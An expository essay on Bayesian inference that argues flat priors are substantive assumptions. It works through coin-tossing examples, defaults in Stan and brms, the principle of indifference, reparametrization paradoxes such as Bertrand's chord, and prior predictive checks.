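# Why a uniform Bayesian prior is a substantive assumption, and where it fails

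## Priors, likelihoods and what happens when no prior is stated

Bayesian inference is a method of learning about an unknown quantity, called a parameter, from data. The parameter might be the chance that a coin lands heads, or the effect of a drug on blood pressure. The analyst describes it with a probability distribution, then revises that distribution by a fixed rule after collecting data. The rule requires a starting distribution, the prior, which weights the parameter's possible values before the analyst takes the data into account.

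Many people who use Bayes' rule would rather not choose a prior. Two analysts with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data, and a critic can always ask why they chose one prior over another. The usual solution is to spread the weight evenly over all the values, which gives a flat, or uniform, prior. Others leave the prior out of the formula, which gives the same result. Scholars have disputed since the nineteenth century whether a flat prior is free of assumptions.

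### Bayes' theorem and ten tosses of a coin

Write θ for the parameter and y for the data. Bayes' theorem is then

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

The prior is p(θ). The term p(y | θ) is the probability of the data given a parameter value. When the analyst holds the data fixed and lets θ vary, this term becomes the likelihood, a curve that shows how probable the observed data are under each value of θ. The posterior, p(θ | y), is the distribution of the parameter given the data. The denominator in Bayes' theorem adds up likelihood times prior over every value of θ. It is a single number that only scales the posterior so that its total is 1, so the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior.

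Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and θ is its chance of heads. The likelihood is

$$p(y \mid \theta) = 120\,\theta^{7}(1-\theta)^{3}$$

where 120 is the number of orders in which 7 heads and 3 tails can come. The curve peaks at θ = 0.7, where the data have probability 0.267. A fair coin, θ = 0.5, gives them probability 0.117, so the data favour 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of about 2.3.

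A flat prior on the chance of heads has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying the likelihood by 1 changes nothing, so the posterior density is the likelihood divided by the area under its curve, 1/11, which gives 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is a Beta density, meaning one proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for some positive a and b. The flat prior is itself Beta(1, 1). Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive the general rule that a Beta(a, b) prior and y heads in n tosses give a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior. With the flat prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior is Beta(8, 4).

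The highest point of the Beta(8, 4) curve, the posterior mode, lies at 7/10 = 0.70. Its mean is 8/12, or 0.67. The two differ because the curve has a longer tail on the left, which drags the mean down. Sosa and colleagues also write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion of heads:

$$\frac{a+y}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{y}{n}$$

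With a = b = 1, the posterior mean is (2/12)(0.5) + (10/12)(0.7). The flat prior has the same effect on the mean as two extra tosses, one head and one tail. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the prior's weight would shrink to 2/1002 and the mean would be 0.6996.

The posterior mode is also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For the coin, the central 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.89, which is wide because there were only ten tosses. A hyperparameter is a parameter of the prior, such as a and b in the coin example. In a study of many schools, the spread of the teaching effect from school to school is also a hyperparameter.

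The marginal likelihood, the denominator of Bayes' theorem, is the probability of the data after averaging the likelihood over the prior. For the coin's 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is 1/11 under the flat prior, as it is for every other possible count from 0 to 10. These eleven probabilities make up the prior predictive distribution, the distribution that the model and prior together imply for the data before the first toss.

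A prior is proper if its total mass is finite, so that it can be scaled to 1, and improper if the total is infinite. The flat prior on the interval from 0 to 1 is proper. A flat prior on the whole real line, the natural one for a drug effect that could be any number, is improper because any constant height over an infinite line encloses an infinite area. Improper priors also occur on bounded intervals. The course chapter *Priors* gives the example of a Beta prior with a and b both pushed to 0, whose density 1/(θ(1 − θ)) rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior, as this one does with 7 heads and 3 tails, which give Beta(7, 3). If all ten tosses had come up heads, the posterior would also be improper, with infinite mass near θ = 1 and no mean or credible interval.

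### Leaving the prior out of the formula

Now let the prior be flat at some height c. The constant appears above and below the line in Bayes' theorem and cancels:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{c\,p(y \mid \theta)}{\int c\,p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{\int p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta}$$

An analyst who leaves out the prior and rescales the likelihood to integrate to 1 also gets the right-hand side. Leaving out the prior is therefore the same calculation as using a flat one, whatever its height c. Because c cancels, an improper flat prior, which has no correct height, can also be used in the formula, provided the integral in the denominator is finite.

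Under a flat prior, the posterior is the likelihood multiplied by a constant, which does not move the peak. The posterior mode is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ at which the likelihood is highest. For the coin, this is 0.70. The equality does not extend to the posterior mean, which is 0.67, so an analyst who reports the mean gives an answer visibly affected by the flat prior.

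Under a uniform prior, the posterior mode is the maximum likelihood estimate. Stan, a widely used programming language for Bayesian models, can either draw random samples from the posterior or find its highest point. The command-line guide to its *Optimization* routine demonstrates the second option with a series of yes-or-no outcomes and a uniform prior on the chance of a yes. The routine returns 0.20, which the guide explains is the maximum likelihood estimate because the prior was uniform. The log posterior density there, up to a constant, is −5.004. That equals 2 ln 0.2 + 8 ln 0.8, the log likelihood of two successes in ten trials, because the uniform prior adds only ln 1, which is zero.

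One setting can break the match. By default, according to the reference manual's chapter *Optimization*, the routine looks for the mode on the scale the user declared for the parameter. An optional adjustment makes it use a transformed, unbounded scale instead, which for a probability is the log odds. In the worked example, the mode on that scale would correspond to a probability of 0.25, though the data and the prior are the same.

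### What current software does by default

What happens when a user leaves out a prior depends on the program. BUGS, an older family of programs that includes WinBUGS and JAGS, requires the user to define every variable, so a prior can't be left unstated. But in Stan, according to its *Transitioning from BUGS*, a parameter declared without a distribution has a flat prior on the scale of its declaration. A parameter declared to lie between 0 and 1 gets the uniform prior on that interval, and one declared as a real number with no limits gets an improper uniform prior from minus infinity to infinity.

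The first model in version 2.39 of the Stan User's Guide is a simple linear regression with an intercept, a slope and a noise level σ, none of which has a stated prior. The intercept and slope therefore have flat priors over the real line, and σ has a flat prior over the non-negative numbers. The guide accepts improper priors if the posterior is proper. It adds that there is no general way to check this, though giving every parameter a proper prior guarantees it.

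Stan's compiler does not warn about a missing prior unless the user turns on pedantic mode, which flags each parameter that has none. Pedantic mode also flags uniform distributions that the user has written explicitly, unless their limits match the parameter's declared limits. The stated reasons are that people are seldom sure a parameter lies inside a fixed range, and that the abrupt edge of a uniform density causes trouble for Stan's sampling algorithm. The suggested replacement for a uniform prior on 0 to 1 is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

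Many people use Stan only through brms, a package for the statistical language R that turns a short regression formula into a Stan program. The package has its own default priors, only some of which are flat.

| Parameter in a brms model | Default prior | Flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients, such as a treatment effect | Constant over the real line | Yes, improper |
| Threshold spacing in ordinal models with equal spacing | Constant over the real line | Yes, improper |
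| Mean and standard deviation of a predictor measured with error | Constant over all allowed values | Yes, improper |
| Autoregression and moving-average coefficients | Constant between −1 and 1 | Yes, proper |
| Correlations among group-level effects | Equal density for every correlation matrix | Yes, proper |
| Standard deviation between groups | Half Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale at least 2.5 | No |
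| Residual standard deviation σ | Half Student-t, scaled in the same way | No |
| Degrees of freedom of Student-t noise | Gamma(2, 0.1), with a lower bound of 1 | No |
| Shape of a negative binomial | Inverse-gamma(0.4, 0.3) | No |

A half Student-t distribution is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so it favours moderate values but allows large ones. The scale of this prior depends on the spread of the outcome variable, which adapts the default to the units of the data. The prior is weakly informative, meaning that it is proper and rules out absurd values without using everything the analyst knows. According to the package's documentation, it is used because a little regularisation improves the sampling algorithm's convergence. The documentation also describes all the defaults for family-specific parameters, which include σ and the threshold spacing, as weakly informative.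 This is wrong for the threshold spacing, whose default is flat over the whole real line.

Fitting an ordinary regression in brms with the default priors puts a flat prior on the coefficients, which are usually the quantities of interest, and an informative prior on the noise. The function documented on brms' *default_prior.default* page lists a model's parameters before fitting. It leaves the prior column empty unless the package has an internal default, so a flat prior appears as a blank and is easy to overlook.

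rstanarm, another R package built on Stan, takes the other course. Its defaults are weakly informative with very few exceptions, and that includes the regression coefficients. Two people can therefore fit the same regression to the same data, one in each package, type no prior at all, and end up with different models. Neither package's default is the "no prior" option, because there isn't one.

### The principle of indifference

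The traditional argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, known earlier as the principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, possibilities get equal probability when there is no definite reason to think one more probable than another. A gambler with no reason to favor any face of a die assigns 1/6 to each.

*The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) traces the use of uniform priors to the gambling problems with which probability theory began. Thomas Bayes used one for an unknown chance of success in 1763. Kass and Wasserman report the historian Stephen Stigler's reading that Bayes argued from the number of successes, which can be observed. On this reading, Bayes held that every possible number of successes should be equally probable before any trials, however many trials there are, which gives the 1/11 in the coin example.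 In 1820 Pierre-Simon Laplace appealed to the lack of a sufficient reason for unequal probabilities. Howson and Urbach, two philosophers of science, credit Johannes von Kries with stating the idea as a principle in 1886, and the economist John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921.

For the six faces of a die, the principle picks out a single distribution. For a parameter that can take any value in a range, it gives the flat prior, which leads to paradoxes because what counts as even depends on how one measures or divides the possibilities. Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist who did most to revive Bayesian methods between the wars, kept the principle anyway, calling it "merely a formal way of expressing ignorance". He put a constant density on parameters that range over a bounded interval or the whole real line, and did not worry that the second is improper.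 For a standard deviation, which has to be positive, he used a density proportional to 1/σ. His account of what such a prior is changed over time. In 1931 he held that a body of data gives any proposition exactly one probability. By the 1950s, Kass and Wasserman find, he treated the choice of a starting prior as a convention that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they had settled the units of measurement.

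## Why a flat prior is a claim and not an absence of claims

Someone who fits a regression in brms without specifying a prior gets a flat prior on the coefficients. This is an assumption about the coefficients, though the user may well feel that they have assumed nothing. The argument that it is an assumption has four premises.

1. A posterior needs a weighting of the parameter's values. Without a prior to multiply, the likelihood gives no probabilities for the values themselves.
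2. A constant is one weighting among many.
3. A constant weighting fixes the odds between any two bounded intervals, and those odds are the ratio of the intervals' lengths.
4. Those odds can be wrong about the quantity under study.

Anyone who reports a posterior from a flat prior has relied on odds that may be wrong. A flat prior on a coin's chance of heads puts probability 0.10 on values between 0.45 and 0.55, so it gives nine-to-one odds that the chance differs from 0.5 by more than 0.05. Those odds are poor for an ordinary coin, though they might be reasonable for the success rate of an untried drug.

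The astronomer David Hogg goes further, calling a very broad prior "just as severe an assumption as any other prior" in a passage that the mathematician John D. Cook quotes on his blog. A reader objects below the post that a prior with all its weight on a single value is far more severe, because no data could change it. The reader is right, but Hogg's stronger statement isn't necessary here, because a mild assumption is still an assumption.

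On the whole real line, a flat prior gives extreme odds against the parameter lying within any bound B, however large. The values between −B and B fill a length of 2B, while the values between B and 1,000B, counted on both sides of zero, fill a length of 1,998B. The prior therefore favours the outer region by 999 to 1. Replacing 1,000 with larger numbers increases these odds without limit.

The epidemiologists Greenland and Poole (2013) give a medical example in which the parameter is the logarithm of a ratio of death rates, comparing an approved chemotherapy for glioma, a brain tumour, with radiation. A flat prior on this parameter makes ratios of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ equally credible, although a single death among the chemotherapy patients would disprove the first and a single survivor would disprove the last. It also gives the interval from ½ to 2, where most doctors would expect the ratio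 to be, the same weight as the interval from 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵⁰.

There is also some evidence about which odds would suit ordinary research. In *A default prior for regression coefficients*, van Zwet (2018) collected 576 p-values from 50 medical papers and estimated the size of the underlying effects relative to their standard errors (the standard error measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample). A normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.28 standard errors, described them well. About 95% of effects would then lie within 2.5 standard errors of zero, whereas the flat prior gives unlimited odds that an effect lies outside that range. Van Zwet left out p-values below 0.001, which removes the largest effects, although he thinks other biases make 1.28 too high.

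### Estimates and intervals without a prior

Many analysts never compute a posterior. They report a maximum likelihood estimate or a 95% confidence interval and can truthfully say they used no prior. The argument does not apply to them, because its first premise is about posteriors.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the coin's chance of heads, 0.70, does not assign probabilities to the possible values of that chance. It equals the posterior mode under a flat prior on the chance of heads, but using the estimate does not commit an analyst to that prior. Converted to log odds, the same estimate is also the posterior mode under a flat prior on the log odds, which is a different prior. If matching a posterior mode committed an analyst to the prior behind it, this analyst would hold two incompatible priors.

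If we compute 95% confidence intervals from repeated samples, 95% of them would contain the true value, whatever that value is. This guarantee does not apply to a single observed interval, which contains the true value either 100% or 0% of the time, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. According to *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, it is reasonable to be 95% confident that the true mean lies between the interval's lower and upper endpoints, if this means an average over repeated samples. The same reasoning does not justify 95% confidence that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, because filling in the numbers means conditioning on the data instead of averaging over samples.

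Greenland and Poole give an example in which the logarithm of a ratio is estimated at 1.40 with a standard error of 0.60, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.25 to 13.2. With a flat prior on the logarithm, the posterior probability that the ratio lies in this interval is also 95%. With the default prior that van Zwet recommends, a normal distribution centred on zero whose standard deviation equals the standard error, this probability drops to 87%, and the central estimate of the ratio falls from 4.06 to 2.01. The interval procedure still covers the true value in 95% of samples, since that calculation involves no prior. But the 95% probability for this particular ratio depends on the flat prior, or on something close to it.

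Kass and Wasserman note that for a normal mean with known standard deviation, the usual interval has 95% coverage and, under a flat prior, 95% posterior probability. The two figures agree because of the model. They also report Dennis Lindley's 1958 proof that, for models with one parameter and a single number that sums up the data, confidence intervals built by R. A. Fisher's method match the posterior from some prior only if the parameter shifts the distribution without changing its shape, or does so after a change of scale. The coin does not meet this condition. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, the standard exact confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93, while the flat prior's credible interval runs from 0.39 to 0.89.

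Anyone who says "there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies between 1.25 and 13.2" is committed to a flat prior. Van Zwet describes this as implicit use of the flat prior. The two-sided p-value in the example above is 0.02, and anyone who concludes from it that there is a 1% probability that the true effect has the opposite sign has also used the flat prior.

Gelman (2017) likewise holds that a confidence interval has its usual Bayesian interpretation only with a flat prior. A commenter on that post replied that realised intervals in standard problems have another legitimate interpretation, which the economists Ulrich Müller and Andriy Norets call bet-proof. Roughly, nobody who sees the data and chooses when to bet against the interval, at the odds its 95% level implies, can expect to profit whatever the true value is. This lets the analyst interpret an interval without a prior, but the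 guarantee is about betting strategies and does not justify the sentence about the ratio.

Greenland and Poole also suggest that an analyst can present the flat-prior posterior as a measure of the information in the data, given the model, before anyone adds prior knowledge. The 95% is then not the analyst's own degree of belief, and readers who take it as a conclusion about the treatment have misread it.

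### Odds from an infinite total

A flat prior on the real line is improper, so it doesn't define a probability that a ratio lies between ½ and 2. A critic of the third premise could therefore argue that the prior makes no claims.

One answer is that it still gives odds. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, build on the work of the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who made conditional probability the basic notion. Let ν(A) be the mass that the prior assigns to a set A. For any A whose mass is finite and above zero, the conditional probability of B given A is

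$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\nu(A \cap B)}{\nu(A)}$$

Suppose the death-rate ratio lies between ⅛ and 8. Under a flat prior on its logarithm, the probability that it lies between ½ and 2 is then exactly ⅓. The height of the prior doesn't affect this result because it cancels, as it does in Bayes' theorem. This is an ordinary probability, and a doctor who knows the record of similar treatments could call it too low.

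A flat prior on the real line leaves some odds undefined, such as those between positive and negative values, which both have infinite mass. That is why the third premise is limited to bounded intervals. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) points out another consequence. Suppose an analyst multiplies a flat prior on a regression coefficient by a proper prior on the noise level σ, as the defaults in brms do. The second factor is only the prior for σ given the coefficient, not the marginal prior for σ, because integrating over all values of the coefficient multiplies it by infinity.

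Another answer is to treat the flat prior as a limit. Multiplying the density of a normal prior with mean zero and variance n by the constant √(2πn) gives exp(−θ²/2n). As n grows, this increases towards 1 at every θ, which is a flat prior. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) prove in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* that when rescaled priors increase steadily in this way, the posterior for any fixed data set converges to the flat prior's posterior, provided that posterior is proper. Truncating the flat prior at ever wider bounds has the same effect.

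The table follows the ratio of 4.06 through a series of widening normal priors on its logarithm.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior probability that the ratio is between 1/100 and 100 | Posterior median of the ratio | Posterior probability of the interval 1.25 to 13.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Over 99.9% | 2.01 | 87% |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 2.80 | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 4.03 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4.06 | 95% |
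| Flat prior | Undefined; the limit is 0 | 4.06 | 95% |

The posterior barely changes after the third row, while the prior keeps getting less plausible. An analyst who defends the flat prior as a stand-in for a very wide proper one must also defend near certainty that the ratio is below 1/100 or above 100. Kass and Wasserman describe the limit of uniform priors on ever longer intervals, in which every bounded set has probability 0 although the whole line still has probability 1.

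Taraldsen and Lindqvist dislike the view that improper priors are "just limits of proper priors". They point out that real numbers are limits of rational numbers, yet people work with real numbers directly, by their own rules. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié give a more technical reason for caution. The improper limit describes a sequence of priors only inside the parameter space, after rescaling, and does not determine how their mass escapes to infinity. Convergence of the posteriors for each data set separately is also a weak guarantee, since it holds even for some flat priors whose posteriors systematically contradict the sampling probabilities. On either account, the flat prior implies odds on the size of the parameter that a person could examine and reject.

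### Whether any distribution can express ignorance

In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher of science John Norton accepts the principle of indifference and concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. This conflicts with one defence of flat priors. Defenders can grant that a constant is one weighting among many and still hold that it is special because it represents the beliefs of someone who knows nothing.

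Norton uses an example from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so each gets probability ⅓. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, we still have no reason to prefer either of the two remaining possibilities, so France gets ½. Kass and Wasserman regard such paradoxes as a minor problem in practice, because scientists use judgment to divide the possibilities in a way that suits their question. Norton would say that people who can do this aren't completely ignorant, since they know which division matters. People usually blame the contradiction on the principle of indifference, but Norton blames the assumption that degrees of belief must add up like probabilities.

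Without that assumption, ignorance takes a single form. Norton asks the reader to imagine a message in code about two things, land and sea, with two code books. What one book lists as "sea" the other lists as "not sea", and so on for every possible message. Someone wholly ignorant of the truth should not change any belief on learning that the other book is in use, so their belief in any statement equals their belief in its negation. Norton adds one modest rule, that a statement can't have less support than another statement that implies it. Writing b for degree of belief, this gives

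$$b(\text{land and sea}) \le b(\text{sea}) = b(\text{not sea}) \le b(\text{not both}) = b(\text{land and sea})$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all of these beliefs are equal. Norton extends the result to every statement that could be either true or false, giving them all the same value, somewhere between certainty and disbelief. No probability distribution can do this. A statement and its negation would each need probability ½, as would "land and sea" and "land without sea". The probabilities of those last two sum to the probability of "land", which would then be certain.

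This supports the second premise, since no distribution, flat or otherwise, represents total ignorance. It also offers a way around the first, because an ignorant person could decline to weight the values. But Norton grants that his ignorance state is not additive and cannot be updated by Bayes' rule, so ten tosses of a coin give the person no way to move from it to a posterior. He answers the charge that the state is useless by pointing to certain indeterministic physical systems, for which he thinks it is the right starting point, but this is little help to someone estimating a drug effect.

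The statistician Peter Walley developed a less drastic alternative in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A person represents weak knowledge by a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest probability that the set allows. The set of all priors gives every uncertain event a range from 0 to 1, which looks like ignorance, but data never narrow it. For a coin, some priors in the set are concentrated around a 0.01 chance of heads and others around 0.99, and for any number of tosses, some are concentrated tightly enough that the results barely move them.

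Walley's 1996 proposal for counts therefore uses a smaller set of priors. One version contains every Beta(a, b) prior with a + b = 2, including the flat prior. Before any tosses, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10, it ranges from 0.58 to 0.75, whereas the flat prior alone gives 0.67. The range shows how much the answer depends on the prior. But the total of 2 is itself an assumption, because it sets how quickly the data narrow the range. With a total of 1, the range after the same tosses would be 0.64 to 0.73.

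Sets of priors work badly around an improper flat prior. Kass and Wasserman consider a set that mixes the flat prior with a small share of any other prior. For a normal mean, the resulting bounds on the posterior mean are minus infinity and plus infinity, because the flat prior is spread so thinly that its density near the data is practically zero and the other prior determines the posterior. A narrower set limits how far the ratio of the densities at any two values may differ from the original prior's ratio. It gives finite bounds but leaves out obvious alternatives. Built around a normal prior with mean 0, it never includes the same normal shifted to another mean, however loose the limit. Norton's objection is more philosophical: every member of these sets still adds up like a probability, and in his view ignorance doesn't, so the set can only imitate it.

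### Judging a prior together with the likelihood

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that an analyst cannot tell from the prior alone whether the wrong odds matter in practice. They focus on the more common case, in which a researcher has data and a model and needs some default prior to proceed. They set aside analyses in which a researcher starts with real beliefs about, say, a physical constant, and then updates them.

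In 75 yes-or-no trials, the choice of prior matters little if 40 succeed. If all 75 succeed, the choice matters when the difference between success rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 has practical importance. Beta(½, ½), for example, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the flat prior does. After 40 successes, the posterior mean is 0.532 under the flat prior and 0.533 under Beta(½, ½). After 75 successes, the probability that the success rate exceeds 0.99 is 53% under the flat prior and 78% under Beta(½, ½).

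A flat prior can assign badly wrong odds and do no harm if the likelihood is concentrated where any sensible prior is nearly constant. It can also do serious harm even when the sample seems large. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study of 3,000 people in which the true effect was almost certainly tiny, and they describe a uniform prior as "a strong statement" that an effect can be large. Someone who uses a flat prior purely as a default need not believe its odds, but they do need to believe that the data make those odds irrelevant, which can be checked and found false.

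Gelman and colleagues suggest checking a prior by the data it would lead one to expect. Their example is a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a prior that restricts the spread of the log odds to values above 3. Such a prior is mathematically valid, but it pushes nearly all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Few real data sets look like that, so in their view it hardly counts as a prior for this problem. A distribution that works well in one model may fail this check in another. An improper flat prior can't be checked in the usual way because its total probability is infinite, so nobody can draw parameter values from it to simulate data.

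Gelman and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their position. An analyst who switches to a more careful prior only after seeing 75 successes in 75 trials is using the data to choose the prior. If the trials had come in one at a time, the first few would also have been all successes, so the analyst would have needed the careful prior from the start. Gelman and colleagues call this incoherent but accept it as unavoidable in much real data analysis, because building a detailed prior is wasted effort when the data turn out to be informative enough.

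## Flat on one scale, uneven on another

An analyst can describe a coin by its chance of heads, by the odds of heads, or by the logarithm of those odds. Although each value on one scale matches exactly one value on the others, a prior that is flat on one scale is uneven on the other two. Anyone who wants a flat prior therefore has to choose a scale, and different choices lead to different posteriors.

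### How a density changes with the scale

A density is probability per unit of length. If φ is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, the probability that θ lies in a short interval has to equal the probability that φ lies in the matching interval. The two densities are therefore related by

$$p(\varphi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

The last factor, called the Jacobian, is the length of θ that corresponds to one unit of φ. The density falls where the new scale stretches a region, because the same probability covers more length, and rises where it compresses one. The blog post *Non-flat implications of flat priors* gives the simplest case, in which halving the length of an interval doubles the density on it. A flat prior stays flat when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, because every region stretches equally, but it becomes uneven under a curved transformation, which stretches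 some regions more than others.

Let θ be the chance of heads and η = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) the log odds. The Jacobian is θ(1 − θ), so a flat prior on θ gives the log odds the density

$$p(\eta) = \theta(1-\theta) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{(1+e^{\eta})^{2}}$$

This is the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at η = 0, where heads and tails are equally likely. It has 95% of its mass between −3.66 and 3.66, the log odds for chances of 0.025 and 0.975. The probability that the log odds fall outside −10 to 10 is about 1 in 11,000.

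Conversely, a flat prior on the log odds of θ gives θ a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1. This prior puts 6.6 times as much mass between 0.90 and 0.99 as between 0.50 and 0.59, an interval of the same length. It is the improper limit of the Beta(a, b) prior as a and b go to 0.

Re-expressing a prior on a new scale leaves all probabilities unchanged, because the Jacobian compensates exactly, but putting a new flat prior on that scale changes them. The posterior mode can move even when the prior stays the same. For two successes in ten trials, Stan's optimiser can estimate θ as 0.20 if it maximises the posterior density on the probability scale and 0.25 if it does so on the log-odds scale. The log-odds density has an extra factor of θ(1 − θ), which moves its peak towards θ = 0.5.

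### A standard deviation on three scales

Statisticians describe the spread of a normal distribution by its standard deviation σ, its variance σ² or the logarithm of σ. The table shows what a flat prior on each implies. In the last two columns, the mean is known and the observations' average squared distance from it is 1.

| Flat prior on | Density this gives σ | Odds that σ is between 10 and 100 rather than between 1 and 10 | Posterior mean of the variance, 10 observations | Posterior mean of the variance, 1,000 observations |
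|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln σ | Proportional to 1/σ | 1 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.002 |
| σ | Constant | 10 to 1 | 1.43 | 1.003 |
| σ² | Proportional to σ | 100 to 1 | 1.67 | 1.004 |

With ten observations, the estimated variance is a third higher under a flat prior on σ² than under a flat prior on ln σ, but with a thousand observations the two estimates are nearly the same.

According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys preferred 1/σ mainly because the rule gives the same prior whichever power of σ it is applied to. For example, applying it to the variance v = σ² gives 1/v, and transforming 1/σ to the variance also gives 1/v, up to a constant. But this agreement holds only for powers of σ. Applying the rule to σ + 1 would give a different prior.

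### The cube factory and Bertrand's chord

The principle of indifference doesn't specify a scale. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that this leads to a contradiction, and Wolfgang Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives this version of the argument. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

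If the cubes have sides between 0 and 2 cm, a flat prior on the side gives a probability of ½ that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. Their volumes lie between 0 and 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cm³, so a flat prior on volume gives ⅛. A flat prior on the area of a face gives ¼. By the change-of-variables rule, the flat prior on volume has density 3s²/8 on the side s, which gives more weight to larger cubes. An engineer who knew how the machine sets its sizes could choose among the three answers, but the puzzle excludes that information.

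In *Problems for Probability*, Norton compares flat priors on two scales that physicists use every day, wavelength and frequency. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so a flat prior on wavelength gives the range from 400 to 500 a probability of ⅓. In frequency, that range covers 150 of the roughly 320 terahertz of visible light, so a flat prior on frequency gives it 47%. Richard von Mises's puzzle about a mixture of wine and water has the same structure, since an analyst can put a flat prior on the ratio of wine to water or on its inverse.

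The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known version in 1889. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle of radius R is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than R/2 from the centre, so the answer depends on the prior for this distance d.

- If d is uniform between 0 and R, the probability is ½.
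- If the two ends of the chord are uniform around the circle, the probability is ⅓. With one end fixed at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circumference. The density of d is then proportional to 1/√(R² − d²).
- If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is ¼, because the inner circle of radius R/2 has a quarter of the area. The density of d is then proportional to d.

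Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong and that the question was badly posed. Norton thinks the chord raises no deeper difficulty than the colours do. The calculation supports this, since the three answers come from three different densities for the same distance.

### Dividing a finite set

The problem affects finite lists of possibilities as well as continuous quantities. A uniform prior gives the man in Keynes's example a ⅓ probability of coming from France if the list separates Ireland from Great Britain, and ½ if it combines them.

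Kass and Wasserman explain that this is the change-of-scale problem in finite form. Merging Ireland and Great Britain turns the three-way list into the two-way list, just as cubing turns side length into volume. A uniform prior on the three-way list therefore gives the merged category a probability of ⅔ and the other category ⅓.

Applying indifference only to the most detailed list of outcomes works in some cases but not others. If two coins have been tossed, the number of heads is 0, 1 or 2, but these shouldn't get ⅓ each, because there are two ways to get one head. The four detailed outcomes get ¼ each. Norton objects that this works because we know the tosses were fair and independent. If we see two coins in a collector's display case, we should expect one head and one tail, because the collector probably wanted to show both sides. The rule also fails for colours, which have no most detailed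 list because any range of wavelengths can be split again.

Norton also gives a finite example. Thirteen squares form a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same sizes, and someone has picked one square. Indifference over the five rows gives the top and bottom squares ⅕ each. Both lie in the middle column, so that column gets at least ⅖, but indifference over the columns gives it ⅕. Someone who applies indifference only to the most detailed list of possibilities can avoid this contradiction by giving each square 1/13, but the middle column then gets 5/13, which violates indifference over both rows and columns.

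### Induced priors and simulated data

Most analyses have several parameters, and the quantity of interest is often a function of them. A prior on the parameters then implies a prior on that quantity, called the induced prior, even if no one calculates it.

*Non-flat implications of flat priors* uses an example from its author's research on voter identification rules in Wisconsin. In one county, 229,625 registered people didn't vote. A fraction ε of them were eligible to vote, and a fraction π of the eligible would have voted without the rule, so the rule kept 229,625 × ε × π people from voting. Independent flat priors on ε and π imply a prior on this number that is far from flat. It gives a 33% chance that the rule kept fewer than a tenth of the 229,625 from voting, and only a 15% chance that it kept more than half from voting. A reader shown this prior would think the researcher had strong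 opinions about the number of lost votes.

An induced prior can be uneven and still be reasonable. Suppose a trial has a yes-or-no outcome, and the success rates of the treated and untreated groups have flat priors. The difference between the rates then has a triangular density that peaks at zero, and there is a 19% chance that the difference is within 0.1 of zero. According to the post, this is better than a flat prior on the difference, which would make huge effects as probable as small ones.

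In a larger model, the analyst can find an induced prior by simulation. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, generates a data set from each draw, and judges whether the data sets are realistic. The prior must be proper, because an improper prior can't be sampled.

A logistic regression of heart disease on age models the log odds of disease at age x as α + βx. An analyst who wants to be vague might give α and β independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 25. The log odds at age 50 then have a standard deviation of about 1,250. Log odds of ±4.6 correspond to probabilities of 1% and 99%, so in 99.7% of draws from the prior, the predicted chance of disease at 50 is below 1% or above 99%. If the analyst simulates the health of 100 people aged 50 for each draw, only about one data set in 300 contains both sick and healthy people.

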